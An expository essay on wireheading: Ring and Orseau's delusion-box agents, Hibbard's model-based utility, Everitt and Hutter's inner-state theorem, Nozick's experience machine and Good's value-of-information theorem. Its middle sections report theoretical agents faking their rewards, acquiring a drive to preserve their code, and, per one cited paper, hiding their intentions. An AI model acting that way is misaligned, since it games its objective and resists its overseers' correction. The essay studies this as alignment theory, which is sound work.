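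Requiring the agent to prove that a change is an improvement wouldn't stop it from using the box, because the box is an improvement by the agent's own measure. Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that it will do better, would not prevent use of the box.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward to fake, but it can fake the observations that determine whether it has met its goal. Suppose a robot meets its goal when it sees a key, an open safe and the contents of the safe, in that order. Getting these observations without the delusion box takes six actions. Since the value of the goal halves with every step, this route is worth 2⁻⁶, or 1/64, whether or not the box exists. If the box exists, it can show the agent the same observations in three steps, which is worth 2⁻³, or 1/8. If the agent assigns probability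 P(DB) to the box existing, trying to use it is worth at least P(DB)/8, which exceeds 1/64 when P(DB) is above 1/8.

In general the threshold is 2^(f − h), where f is the number of actions in the fake and h is the number in the honest route. If opening the safe took 20 actions, a probability of 1 in 131,072 would be enough. The agent has most reason to cheat on goals that take the most actions to reach honestly, and no reason to cheat if the honest route is as short as the fake.

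### Dull inputs and surprising ones

The prediction-seeking agent wants to guess its next observation correctly as often as possible. Each wrong guess rules out programs that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it settles on a program q with prior probability ρ(q). Suppose the program that describes its world exactly has a prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, while all the programs that include a box have a combined prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰. The agent then needs about 10 errors to become convinced that there is a box and about 50 to learn its world in detail. After the first 10, it can set the box to show the same thing at every step, which avoids the other 40 errors but leaves it without a detailed knowledge of its world.

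The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has the highest utility when its history had a low prior probability, because an improbable history rules out many of the programs the agent had considered possible. With the same numbers, the box can't lower the history's probability below 2⁻¹⁰, since the agent wrote the box's program and learns nothing from its output. Observations of the inner environment can lower it towards 2⁻⁵⁰, so the agent prefers those.

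In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau gives the intuition that an agent can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own inputs. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking its inputs, though he wasn't certain. He also distinguished knowledge-seeking from wanting to be able to predict every possible future. An agent with that aim might jump into a trap where its observations are always the same, because it could then predict them perfectly.

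Ring and Orseau claim only that the optimal knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box". This allows occasional use, for instance to find out what the box does. "Optimal" here means that the agent chooses its actions with a correct model of its environment. They expect a learning version of the agent to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it. Orseau later proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that a knowledge-seeker's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run for a class of horizon functions.

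That proof covers only deterministic environments. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) points out that the argument against using the box holds only if the box's programs can't produce all observations at random with equal probability. If they could, the box would surprise the agent endlessly. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and he accepted that one could call this self-delusion.

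Suppose a screen shows one of 1,000 patterns at random at each step. An agent that scores each observation by how improbable it was, measured in bits, gets −log₂(0.001), or about 10 bits, every time it looks. Opening a door when it is 50 per cent sure what lies behind it gives 1 bit, once. The agent will therefore watch the screen, even though watching doesn't change any of its beliefs about the world if it already knows the patterns are random.

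Orseau et al. fixed this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* with an agent that values information gain, the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. For this agent, the screen scores 0 and the door still scores 1. They show that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it couldn't escape.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, compared simplified versions of these agents in simulated mazes. In one small maze, he placed a source of random observations next to the starting square. Two agents that valued improbable observations stayed to watch it, while the information-gain agent explored normally. In another maze, the only random element was a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. After 200 steps there, the information-gain agent had visited an average of 98.8 per cent of the reachable squares, compared with 86.9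 and 72.7 per cent for the other two. Aslanides attributes part of the lowest score to a planning method that handles unbounded utilities badly.

The information-gain agent's score fell to 77.2 per cent when Aslanides gave it a simpler model, in which the location of the dispenser was the only unknown. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random. A knowledge-seeker looks for information only about questions its model can represent, so it may leave much of the world unexamined without faking anything.

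Information gain also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to keep track of its uncertainty about the whole environment. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), methods based on information gain have strong theoretical guarantees but are hard to scale to visual tasks such as Atari games and robotics.

### Fake observations without false beliefs

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only one number in each observation, the reward. The box can pass on everything else, so the agent can collect a perfect reward and still see the world. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and take in information. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace the observations themselves, so they cannot see the world while they use the box, which is why Ring and Orseau find them more like human drug users.

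The word "delusion" can mislead, because an agent that uses the box stops seeing the world but doesn't necessarily believe anything false about it. All three agents use the box because they think it exists, and they know what program they gave it. The reinforcement-learning agent can know that its reward is 1 because of that program. The robot that shows itself an open safe can know that the real safe is shut. It will become less certain about the room as things change there unseen, but its beliefs needn't become false.

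By the definition of map falsification used here, the agents in this analysis are tampering with their sensors and don't need to falsify their maps. They get the observations they expect and value, so the utility they forecast matches the utility they get. Scoring plans with their present models doesn't prevent this tampering, because those models correctly predict what the box will deliver.

As with the painted gauge, the box would give the agent a false model of the world only if the agent forgot what it had done or its updating routine didn't account for it. Many simple learning systems don't represent their own sensors, so they would make the second mistake. Ring and Orseau's agents wouldn't, because they consider every program that could explain their observations, including programs that contain a delusion box.

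### When the environment can change the agent's code

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The agents described so far have the same protection, so they risk nothing by using the box. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau remove this protection. They store the agent's code in the inner environment, where other things can read and change it, while an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent can now die, in the sense that a change to its code can stop it from pursuing its utility function.

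For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. They show that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can have exactly the same preferences. Their argument uses a special case in which the only possible programs are the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. While the original program is running, the optimal agent sets the box to give a reward of 1. If the environment replaces the agent with the simpleton, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function.

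Suppose the agent looks 100 steps ahead. A plan that keeps its code intact throughout scores 100. A plan with a 10 per cent chance that the code is permanently replaced at the start scores 90, whatever it achieves in the world. The designers' reward no longer affects how the agent ranks plans. The agent still needs accurate information about what might change its code, and it can let that information through the box while it fakes the reward.

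The desire to survive can also limit what an agent learns. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the agent thinks deletion is likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

For the goal-seeker and the predictor, survival conflicts with using the box, because they need to watch for threats and the box replaces the observations that would reveal them. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, which could mean hiding, removing threats or negotiating, or it might pursue its goal honestly. The predictor is in a worse position, because it makes prediction errors when it looks at the world. The knowledge-seeker also wants to keep its code intact, since it needs its intelligence to learn, but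 staying intact doesn't benefit it unless it learns something new.

The survival result depends on how the rewards compare with what the agent would get after its code changes. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the faked reward is 1 and the simpleton gets 0. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) mention earlier work in which death gives a reward of 0 and agents whose rewards are negative become suicidal. If the best reward the box could produce were −1 per step, an agent would expect −100 from surviving 100 steps and would prefer to die sooner.

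An agent can have a reason to stay alive even without a delusion box. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while another gives 2 but carries a 50 per cent chance of ending everything. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the safe action has a total value of 1 and the risky one 2/3. This agent is cautious because death would end its future rewards, but it would take the risk for a large enough real reward. An agent with the box would not, because it already has the maximum reward at every step and can only lose it.

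*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to agents that haven't yet tampered with anything. An agent that expects to be able to tamper with its reward later already has a reason to preserve itself and hide its intentions. Whether such an agent would be dangerous in practice depends on its abilities and on how closely it resembles the ideal reward-maximiser.

### The strength of the argument

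Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. *Model-based Utility Functions* also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, but points out that they apply to a wide range of agents because they work for any prior ρ and don't depend on the details of AIXI. Later papers have generally accepted the conclusion about reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* adopts Ring and Orseau's function d to represent interference with a reward signal, and *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites them for the view that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking".

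The weakest step seems to be "eventually", which assumes that the agent will find the box. The threshold determines what an agent will do once P(DB) is high enough, but doesn't guarantee that P(DB) will get there. Aslanides describes a 2010 theorem by Orseau showing that AIXI can decide its present behaviour is good enough and stop exploring. In one of the AIXIjs simulations, an agent starts out almost sure that the squares next to it are traps. There are no traps, but the agent sits in a corner for the whole run, losing 1 point per step, because it expects to lose 5 per step in a trap. An agent with similar beliefs about its own sensors might never learn that it could control them, and an agent that earns 0.95 without the box has little to gain by looking for it.

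AIXIjs also includes an early demonstration of wireheading, with the same kind of blue tile that Majha and colleagues later used in their simulations. The agent, which can plan six steps ahead, searches for the dispenser until the tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. After that every action earns the maximum reward, so the agent does nothing useful. Aslanides says that wireheading is, almost by definition, the most rational thing for a reward-maximiser to do. Neither this demonstration nor the later simulations explain how an agent would come to have the shortcut in its model.

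The agents are also far from anything engineers can build. They have unlimited computing power, and in the second half of the paper they run on a machine that nothing in the world can damage. The equivalence with the survival agent covers only the optimal reward-maximiser in a world with two possible programs. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same from learning agents under less special conditions, and this does follow easily if an agent must keep its code to keep its faked reward. But an agent that could get the box to keep rewarding a modified version of itself would have less reason to protect the original code.

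Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it's the only one of the four that behaves as designed. That is a good reason to study it, but people mostly want machines to do things other than learn. A knowledge-seeker would have no reason to clean a dirty room unless cleaning taught it something. Hibbard objects that its utility function is too specialised for the variety of tasks designers have in mind, and that it could still take harmful actions in order to learn.

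All four agents have utility functions that depend on their observations, or on how probable those observations were. Three can therefore get everything they value from the box. The fourth can't, but only because it values observations it was unable to predict. The argument doesn't apply to an agent whose utility function refers to the state of the world that produces its observations. Hibbard responded to Ring and Orseau by defining utility on the agent's learned model of the world.

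## Goals defined on the agent's own model of the world

People can care about things they aren't observing. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight as he writes. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, infers from their silence that they are resting, and judges that they are reasonably happy. These beliefs come from a mental model he built from earlier observations. Because he wants the dogs to be well, he would act to avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

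Hibbard proposed that artificial agents compute utility in the same way. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. By contrast, Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser and goal-seeker use their models only to predict what they will observe. Engineers often define goals on models they have written themselves, and Hibbard extended this to models that the agent has to learn.

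### From a history to a score

The history h contains every action the agent has taken and every observation it has received. Candidate models are programs that take in actions and produce observations, partly at random. For each program q, P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h when given the actions in h. The prior probability ρ(q) is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, which favors shorter programs. The agent adopts the program with the highest value of P(h | q) · ρ(q). A program that is two bits longer than another has a quarter of the prior, so the agent chooses it over the other only if it makes the history more than four times as probable.

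The adopted program has internal states that need not appear in its output. The second step computes utility from them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the program's hidden states, and the sum runs over all such histories. P(z | h, q) is the probability of z given the model q and h, the record of everything the agent has done and observed. The designer's utility function u_q assigns a value to each combination of h and z, and u(h) is the average of these values, weighted by probability. The planner forecasts the histories that each action could lead to and picks the action with the highest expected total of u(h), usually with less weight on later steps.

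Suppose the agent that looks after the house by the river gets a utility of 1 for a dry cellar and 0 for a flooded one. If its history h implies a 30 per cent chance that the cellar is flooded, u(h) is 0.7. If the agent tapes a picture of a dry cellar over the camera, h includes that action, so the picture carries no information about the cellar and u(h) stays at 0.7. A utility function based only on the camera image would rise to 1.

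This looks like belief-scoring, since u(h) depends on what the agent will believe at the end of h. It avoids the painted gauge because the agent's current model turns h into beliefs, and because h includes the agent's own actions. Under those conditions, belief-scoring and world-scoring agree. Hibbard stresses that u(h) must take the actions into account, because otherwise the agent couldn't allow for having blocked its own view. A real agent would also have to revise q as its history grew, which raises the separate problem of whether it would steer the revision.

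### Three hidden variables and a blindfold

Hibbard's first example is a small world with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). At each step they change as follows:

- s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on at the previous step, and otherwise turns off. With probability 0.01, it does the opposite.
- r copies the previous value of s.
- v copies the previous value of r.

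Unless s does the opposite of what its rule says, which amounts to a flip, the three variables go through the same seven configurations again and again. (If all three are off, they stay off until the next flip.)

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

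The agent normally sees s and v. It also has a switch that replaces both observations with values it chooses, which is a simple delusion box. At each step it guesses r, and it gets a utility of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. It can't influence s, r or v.

The agent doesn't know these rules at the start, so Hibbard gives it a training period in which a different utility function makes it explore. Two on-off variables alone can't produce a pattern that repeats every seven steps, so the agent can infer that there is a third. If it uses the switch for a few steps and then stops, the pattern usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so something behind the observations must have kept the cycle going. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern. He argues that after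 a long training period the agent will very probably have learned them, although a run of coincidences could mislead it, for example if the flips happened to coincide with one of its own actions.

After training, the agent switches to its permanent goal of matching "the environment variable that is not observed". In the learned model, this description fits r.

An agent that keeps watching can guess r correctly every time, because r is a copy of the s that it saw one step earlier. Hibbard puts the rate at 0.99 in his later book, but by his own rules it is 1. The difference doesn't affect the argument. If the agent uses the switch, it has to run the cycle forward in its head from the last configuration it saw. The chance that no flip has occurred in 50 blind steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. After a flip the agent's count is wrong, and its guesses do no better than chance. The chance of a right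 guess therefore falls towards one half:

| Blind steps so far | Chance that no flip has occurred | Chance that the current guess is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% |
| 200 | 13% | 55% |

Even one blind step lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.01, because the agent misses one value of s and has to predict it. Hibbard states in Proposition 3 that an agent with this model and this utility function will not choose the delusion box. An agent in the same world that got its utility from seeing both visible variables on would behave differently, because it would see this in two steps out of seven by watching but could see it at every step with the switch.

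In his second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent normally observes. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent has to predict it one step ahead. An agent that observes the variable can predict it with certainty in three steps out of four and has an even chance in the fourth, so its average utility is 0.875. If it never observes the variable, its average utility is 0.5. The agent can distinguish the variable from its observation because, when it fakes the observation for a step or two and then stops, it sees the old value again.

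Hibbard generalises from the two examples. To maximise utility, such agents must "sharpen the probabilities" in the formula for u(h) by estimating the hidden states more accurately, which requires them to keep observing the environment.

### Why the agent keeps looking

Hibbard acknowledges that he has given examples, not a proof that covers a broad class of agents. In his examples, the agent has two reasons not to fake its observations. Faking them doesn't increase its utility, which depends on the hidden variable, and real observations improve its next guess. The first reason applies to any goal that refers only to hidden states, as long as the model represents the faking correctly, but whether the second applies depends on the task.

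Both of Hibbard's tasks reward correct guesses, so accurate beliefs are always useful. Suppose instead that the agent got a utility of 1 whenever r was on and still couldn't influence r. Its expected utility would be the forecast probability that r is on, which is the same whether or not it watches. Sharper probabilities wouldn't help it, so it would be indifferent to using the switch. Under the usual assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent like this, but raises it only if the information might change a decision. Most useful tasks involve such decisions. A robot cleaning a floor, for example, has to know where the dirt is.

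Hibbard points out that the same thing happens in a deterministic world. If s never flipped, an agent that had learned the cycle and its place in it could keep track by counting, and continued observation would have no value. Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. This seems right, but it shows only that observation has some value, which may be less than the utility lost by observing. If s flipped once in 100,000 steps and running the camera reduced utility by 0.001 per step, the agent would do better to leave the camera off except for occasional checks. This would economise on observation while keeping the agent's beliefs as accurate as the goal required.

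The argument also assumes that the learned model is accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair for errors unrelated to the agent's goal, but it is weaker for errors that make a plan look better than it is, because a planner that compares many plans will tend to pick the overrated ones.

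In the same note, Hibbard says his own motives work this way. He avoids methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that, as an addict, he would stop valuing his health and his wife, though he values both now. But this example seems to support judging plans by present values, a different protection that doesn't stop an agent from faking its observations. The dogs are the better example because his concern for them is about something he can't see.

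### Writing a goal for a model that doesn't exist yet

The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned the model the goal will apply to. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can supply both the model and the goal. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, the designer can't write a model-based goal. The physical world is in between, because people know that it contains things such as humans, buildings and crops but can't write a complete model of it.

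For that case, Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification to match against its model once it has learned one. The specification could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. For example, a utility function might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would need to find the parts of its model that stand for John Smith and for his health. If nothing in the model fits, or several things do, the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. Hibbard doesn't work out how to do the matching and assumes that suitable algorithms exist. In his examples, the agent has only a few variables to choose from.

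Rewards don't have this difficulty, since the person who hands them out can recognise a healthy John Smith without describing him to a computer. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, considers the utility-function approach strictly harder, because the designer has to know the function ahead of time, but also strictly safer. Any reward scheme can be written as a utility function that returns the reward, so utility functions can do everything rewards can. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* adds that the agent's representation of the world may be opaque to its designers, as in a neural network, in which case they may be unable to find the part that stands for John Smith.

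In defence, Hibbard argues that every approach needs prior knowledge. A designer who knew nothing about the environment couldn't define a sensible function of observations either. In his view, a reward signal that accurately guided the agent's actions would already be a substantial piece of knowledge about the environment.

A commenter on Heinisch's post raised a more serious objection by asking how an agent that has only its sensory data could tell real utility from apparent utility. In Hibbard's examples, the agent learns the difference by faking its observations, stopping, and finding that the world continued independently of them. If it had never touched the switch during training, nothing in its history would have distinguished the variable in the second example from its observation of that variable. A shorter model could have treated the two as the same thing, like the agent that mistook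 its gauge for the river, and the goal would then have been defined on the observation.

Training therefore has to include cases in which the sensors and the world disagree, and the agent has to be able to find out that they disagreed. This is easy to arrange with one switch and three variables. If the goal is John Smith's health, the designers would have to think of the ways a person can look healthy without being healthy, or rely on the agent to discover them before it has any reason to exploit them.

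### A utility function that endorses self-delusion

In an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter examined Hibbard's claim. They split each state s of the world into an inner state š and a delusion d. The inner state includes everything except the agent's reward channel, so in chess it would include the position on the board. The delusion is the function from their earlier chess example that represents any interference with the reward. If the channel is stuck at 1, d returns 1 for every input.

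They call a utility function inner-state-based if its value depends only on š, so that changing d makes no difference to it. For such a function, they prove that the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ_š B(š | a) · u(š)

where B(š | a) is the probability, by the agent's own model, that the action leads to inner state š. The proof takes three lines. The full sum runs over every pair of š and d. Since u is the same for every d, the probabilities of the different delusions add up and d drops out. The agent therefore can't gain anything directly by deluding itself.

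The theorem is more general than Hibbard's examples because it holds for any inner-state-based goal and any beliefs. But it establishes less, because it covers only a single action followed by a single outcome. The agent never needs its sensors again, so if two actions lead to the same inner state and one of them also breaks the reward channel, the agent is indifferent between them. It has a reason to protect its sensors only when it has later decisions to make, as Hibbard's agents do.

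The theorem also needs its assumption. Everitt and Hutter show this with a utility function that is defined on the state of the world and still rewards self-delusion:

u(s) = d(u′(š))

Here u′ is an ordinary function of the inner state, such as 1 for a won game of chess and −1 for a lost one. The function takes this number and passes it through whatever delusion is in place. There are four cases:

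| Board | Reward channel | Utility from the board alone | Utility from Everitt and Hutter's function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Won | Intact | 1 | 1 |
| Won | Stuck at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost | Intact | −1 | −1 |
| Lost | Stuck at 1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent can play honestly, with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing, or it can jam the channel and be certain to lose. If only the board counts, honest play is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and jamming is worth −1. Under Everitt and Hutter's function, honest play is still worth 0.2, but jamming is worth 1.

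The agent that jams the channel keeps an accurate model of the world throughout. It knows that it has lost the game and that the channel is stuck. Its goal is to be in a state where the channel reports a win, which is still a goal about the world because the channel is part of the world.

Hibbard's two-step procedure permits this too. His u_q takes both the hidden states and the history of observations, so a designer could write a function that ignores the hidden states and returns the latest reward. Protection against wireheading therefore depends on which parts of the model the designer bases the goal on. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from those based on inner states, but Everitt and Hutter think a similar argument applies to both.

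In practice, š and d may be hard to separate. The chessboard is easy to tell apart from the reward wire, but a robot's goal might concern a room that contains its own camera. Everitt and Hutter therefore also consider approximately inner-state-based functions, for which a change in the delusion alone can shift the utility by at most a small amount ε. The value of any action is then within ε of what it would be with intact sensors. The agent can therefore prefer a self-deluding plan to a better honest one only if the honest plan is better by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.05, the agent might accept a real loss of up to 0.1 to delude itself, but not a larger one.

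They suggest that such functions might arise if the agent adds up the value of many small parts of the world, only a few of which belong to the reward channel. This assumes, among other things, that the agent's representation is laid out somewhat like the world and that the designers care roughly equally about all parts of it. They present the idea as tentative and aren't sure it's necessary.

The problem becomes worse if the agent has to learn its utility function from rewards. A function that assigns value to the reward as received is consistent with every reward the agent could get, whether or not the reward channel is intact, so no observation can rule it out. The agent might, however, give this function too little prior probability for it to matter.

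### The experience machine

Everitt and Hutter compare reward-maximisers and utility agents to the two sides in the debate over Nozick's experience machine, since only reward-maximisers would enter the machine.

Nozick (1974) gives three reasons in *The Experience Machine* to stay out of the machine, in which people would spend their lives floating in a tank. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank isn't brave or kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In a 1989 version, he describes a man whose friends only pretend to admire his art and whose children secretly detest him. The man is happy because he thinks he is loved, but he wants that belief to be true.

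In Hibbard's formula, the man's experiences belong to h and his children's feelings belong to z. A utility function that depends only on observations must give the same score to a loved man and a perfectly deceived one. A function of hidden states can score them differently if the model used for scoring contains some information about which is which. Someone deciding whether to enter the machine has that information, because they know they would be entering it.

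The formula also assumes that the agent has a complete record of its past. Nozick specifies that people in the machine's tank won't remember having entered it. An agent that computed u(h) from the memories it would have in the tank would infer from its experience of friendship that it had a friend. Hibbard's agent can't make this mistake, because h contains all its actions and observations, and nothing in his framework can erase them. A physical agent's memory could fail or be edited, so the agent would have to use world-scoring.

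Nozick also imagines a "result machine" that produces in the world any result a person would have produced, and he suspects that people would still object because it would live their lives for them. A utility agent that cared only about the state of the world would not object, since it would value a clean floor equally no matter who had cleaned it. Nozick's first reason therefore involves caring about who does what, as well as valuing the world over experience. Designers could include this concern by using a utility function that takes in the agent's actions as well as the hidden states.

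Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. The main reply is that people refuse to plug in because they prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. De Brigard (2010) tested this by telling people they were already in a machine and offering to disconnect them. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life. Only 13 per cent did so when told they were in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard still defends this reply in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025).

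These results suggest that attachment to the status quo explains part of the original reaction. But about half of the people in two of the three groups would have given up the only life they knew to live in reality, so the results don't suggest that people place no value on it. The reversed question is also biased, because it makes the machine the status quo.

Dan Weijers tried to reduce the bias in both directions by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 55 per cent said Boris should choose the machine, whereas 84 per cent had refused to enter Nozick's original one. However, Boris had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine, and Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone can value reality and still give it up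 for enough pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose the real one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland reports that only one of the 73 people said the choice made no difference, and that most explained that reality matters in itself. The encyclopedia's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that choosing reality sacrifices no happiness when both lives are equally happy, so even someone who is nearly sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case they are wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

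The designer of an artificial agent chooses how much weight its utility gives to the real state of the world, and a small weight gives little protection. Suppose 90 per cent of the agent's utility comes from pleasant observations and 10 per cent from the real state of the world. If the agent scores 0.6 on both without deceiving itself, its utility is 0.6. A machine that scores 1 for observations but leaves the world at 0 would give it a utility of 0.9, so the agent would enter the machine. If the weights were reversed, the machine would give it only 0.1, and the agent would stay out.

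## Why an accurate model helps to improve the world, and when it does not

An agent whose utility depends on the real state of the world has a practical reason to keep its model accurate, because it uses the model to choose its actions. Decision theorists have proved that, under several assumptions, an agent that makes a free observation before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one that chooses without it. When those assumptions fail, an agent may do better by staying ignorant or even by believing something false.

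### The theorem on free information

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof that acting on more evidence never lowers the expected payoff and often raises it, in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse might have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. Under the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so it's unclear why a bettor should prefer the second.

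*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that the idea is older. Frank Ramsey proved a version in an unpublished two-page note in the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage included a proof in a 1954 book on statistics.

Let u(a, s) be the utility of taking action a in state s. For each possible observation e, define

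g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s) · u(a, s)

The term g(a, e) is the part of action a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the agent sees e. An agent that chooses before looking must take the same action in all those cases, so the highest expected utility it can get is maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e). An agent that looks first can choose separately for each observation, which gives it Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e). Looking first can't give a lower expected utility, because the agent can still do what it would have done without looking. It gives a higher one unless the same action is best whatever the agent sees.

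The agent that looks after the house by the river illustrates the proof. The river is high with probability 0.3, sandbags cost 10, and a flood costs 100 if the house is unprotected. Suppose the agent's gauge is right nine times in ten, whether the river is high or low. Each entry below is a cost multiplied by its probability, so lower is better.

| Plan | Gauge reads "high" | Gauge reads "low" | Total |
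| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbags | 3.4 | 6.6 | 10 |
| No sandbags | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Cheaper plan for each reading | 3.4 | 3 | 6.4 |

Without the gauge, the agent has to pick one of the first two rows, and its loss is 10. The gauge lets it take the lower entry in each column, which reduces the loss to 6.4.

Good also applied the theorem to evidence the agent already has. Such evidence is a kind of record, and consulting a record is an observation like any other. So an agent that has painted its gauge can't expect to do better in the world by ignoring its memory of doing so.

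### What the proof assumes

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists several assumptions behind the proof besides free observation. One is that observing something doesn't change it. This assumption fails in an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it and uses it up by lighting it to check that it still works.

The agent must also know that it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action according to its new beliefs. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make them believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. If the agent by the river expected this, it should refuse even a perfect gauge. After reading the gauge, it would leave the house unprotected whenever the river was high and lay sandbags whenever the river was low, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37.

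Strict use of Bayes' rule turns out to be unnecessary. Building on work by Paul Graves, Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds if the agent trusts the beliefs it is about to acquire. For any statement q about the world and any later map m, this means

P(q | the later map is m) = m(q)

An agent meets this condition when it is about to read an accurate gauge, but not when it is about to believe a gauge with a painted-on reading. When an action meets the condition, the utility the agent's later map will show equals the utility its present model forecasts, so following the theorem never leads an agent to falsify its map.

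Another assumption concerns how the agent evaluates actions. An agent that follows evidential decision theory rates an action by how good the news would be that it had taken it. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box holding $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the person to leave the clear one. An evidential decision theorist takes just the opaque box, since doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box before the choice. The theorist refuses to look, because afterward they would take both boxes no matter what they saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. Someone who rates actions by what they cause has no such reason to refuse, since they would take both boxes anyway.

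The guarantee also depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the agent thinks its gauge is perfect, but the gauge is right only 70 per cent of the time. The agent expects a cost of 3, but it will lay sandbags on 42 per cent of nights and leave the house unprotected on the 9 per cent when the river is high and the gauge reads "low". Its actual expected cost is 4.2 + 9 = 13.2, compared with 10 if it had no gauge.

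### How accurate the gauge has to be

If the agent knows how reliable its gauge is, the gauge can't hurt, but it may not help. Sandbags are worth laying whenever the chance of a high river is above 10 per cent.

| Reliability of the gauge | Chance of a high river after a "low" reading | Plan after a "low" reading | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 15.5% | Sandbags | 10 |
| 80% | 9.7% | No sandbags | 9.8 |
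| 90% | 4.5% | No sandbags | 6.4 |
| 100% | 0% | No sandbags | 3 |

The 70 per cent reliable gauge makes the agent's model more accurate. A reading changes the agent's estimate of the probability of a high river from 30 per cent to either 50 or 15.5 per cent. But the agent lays sandbags in both cases, so the gauge saves nothing. A gauge starts to produce savings when its reliability passes about 79.4 per cent, and each extra percentage point after that saves 0.34.

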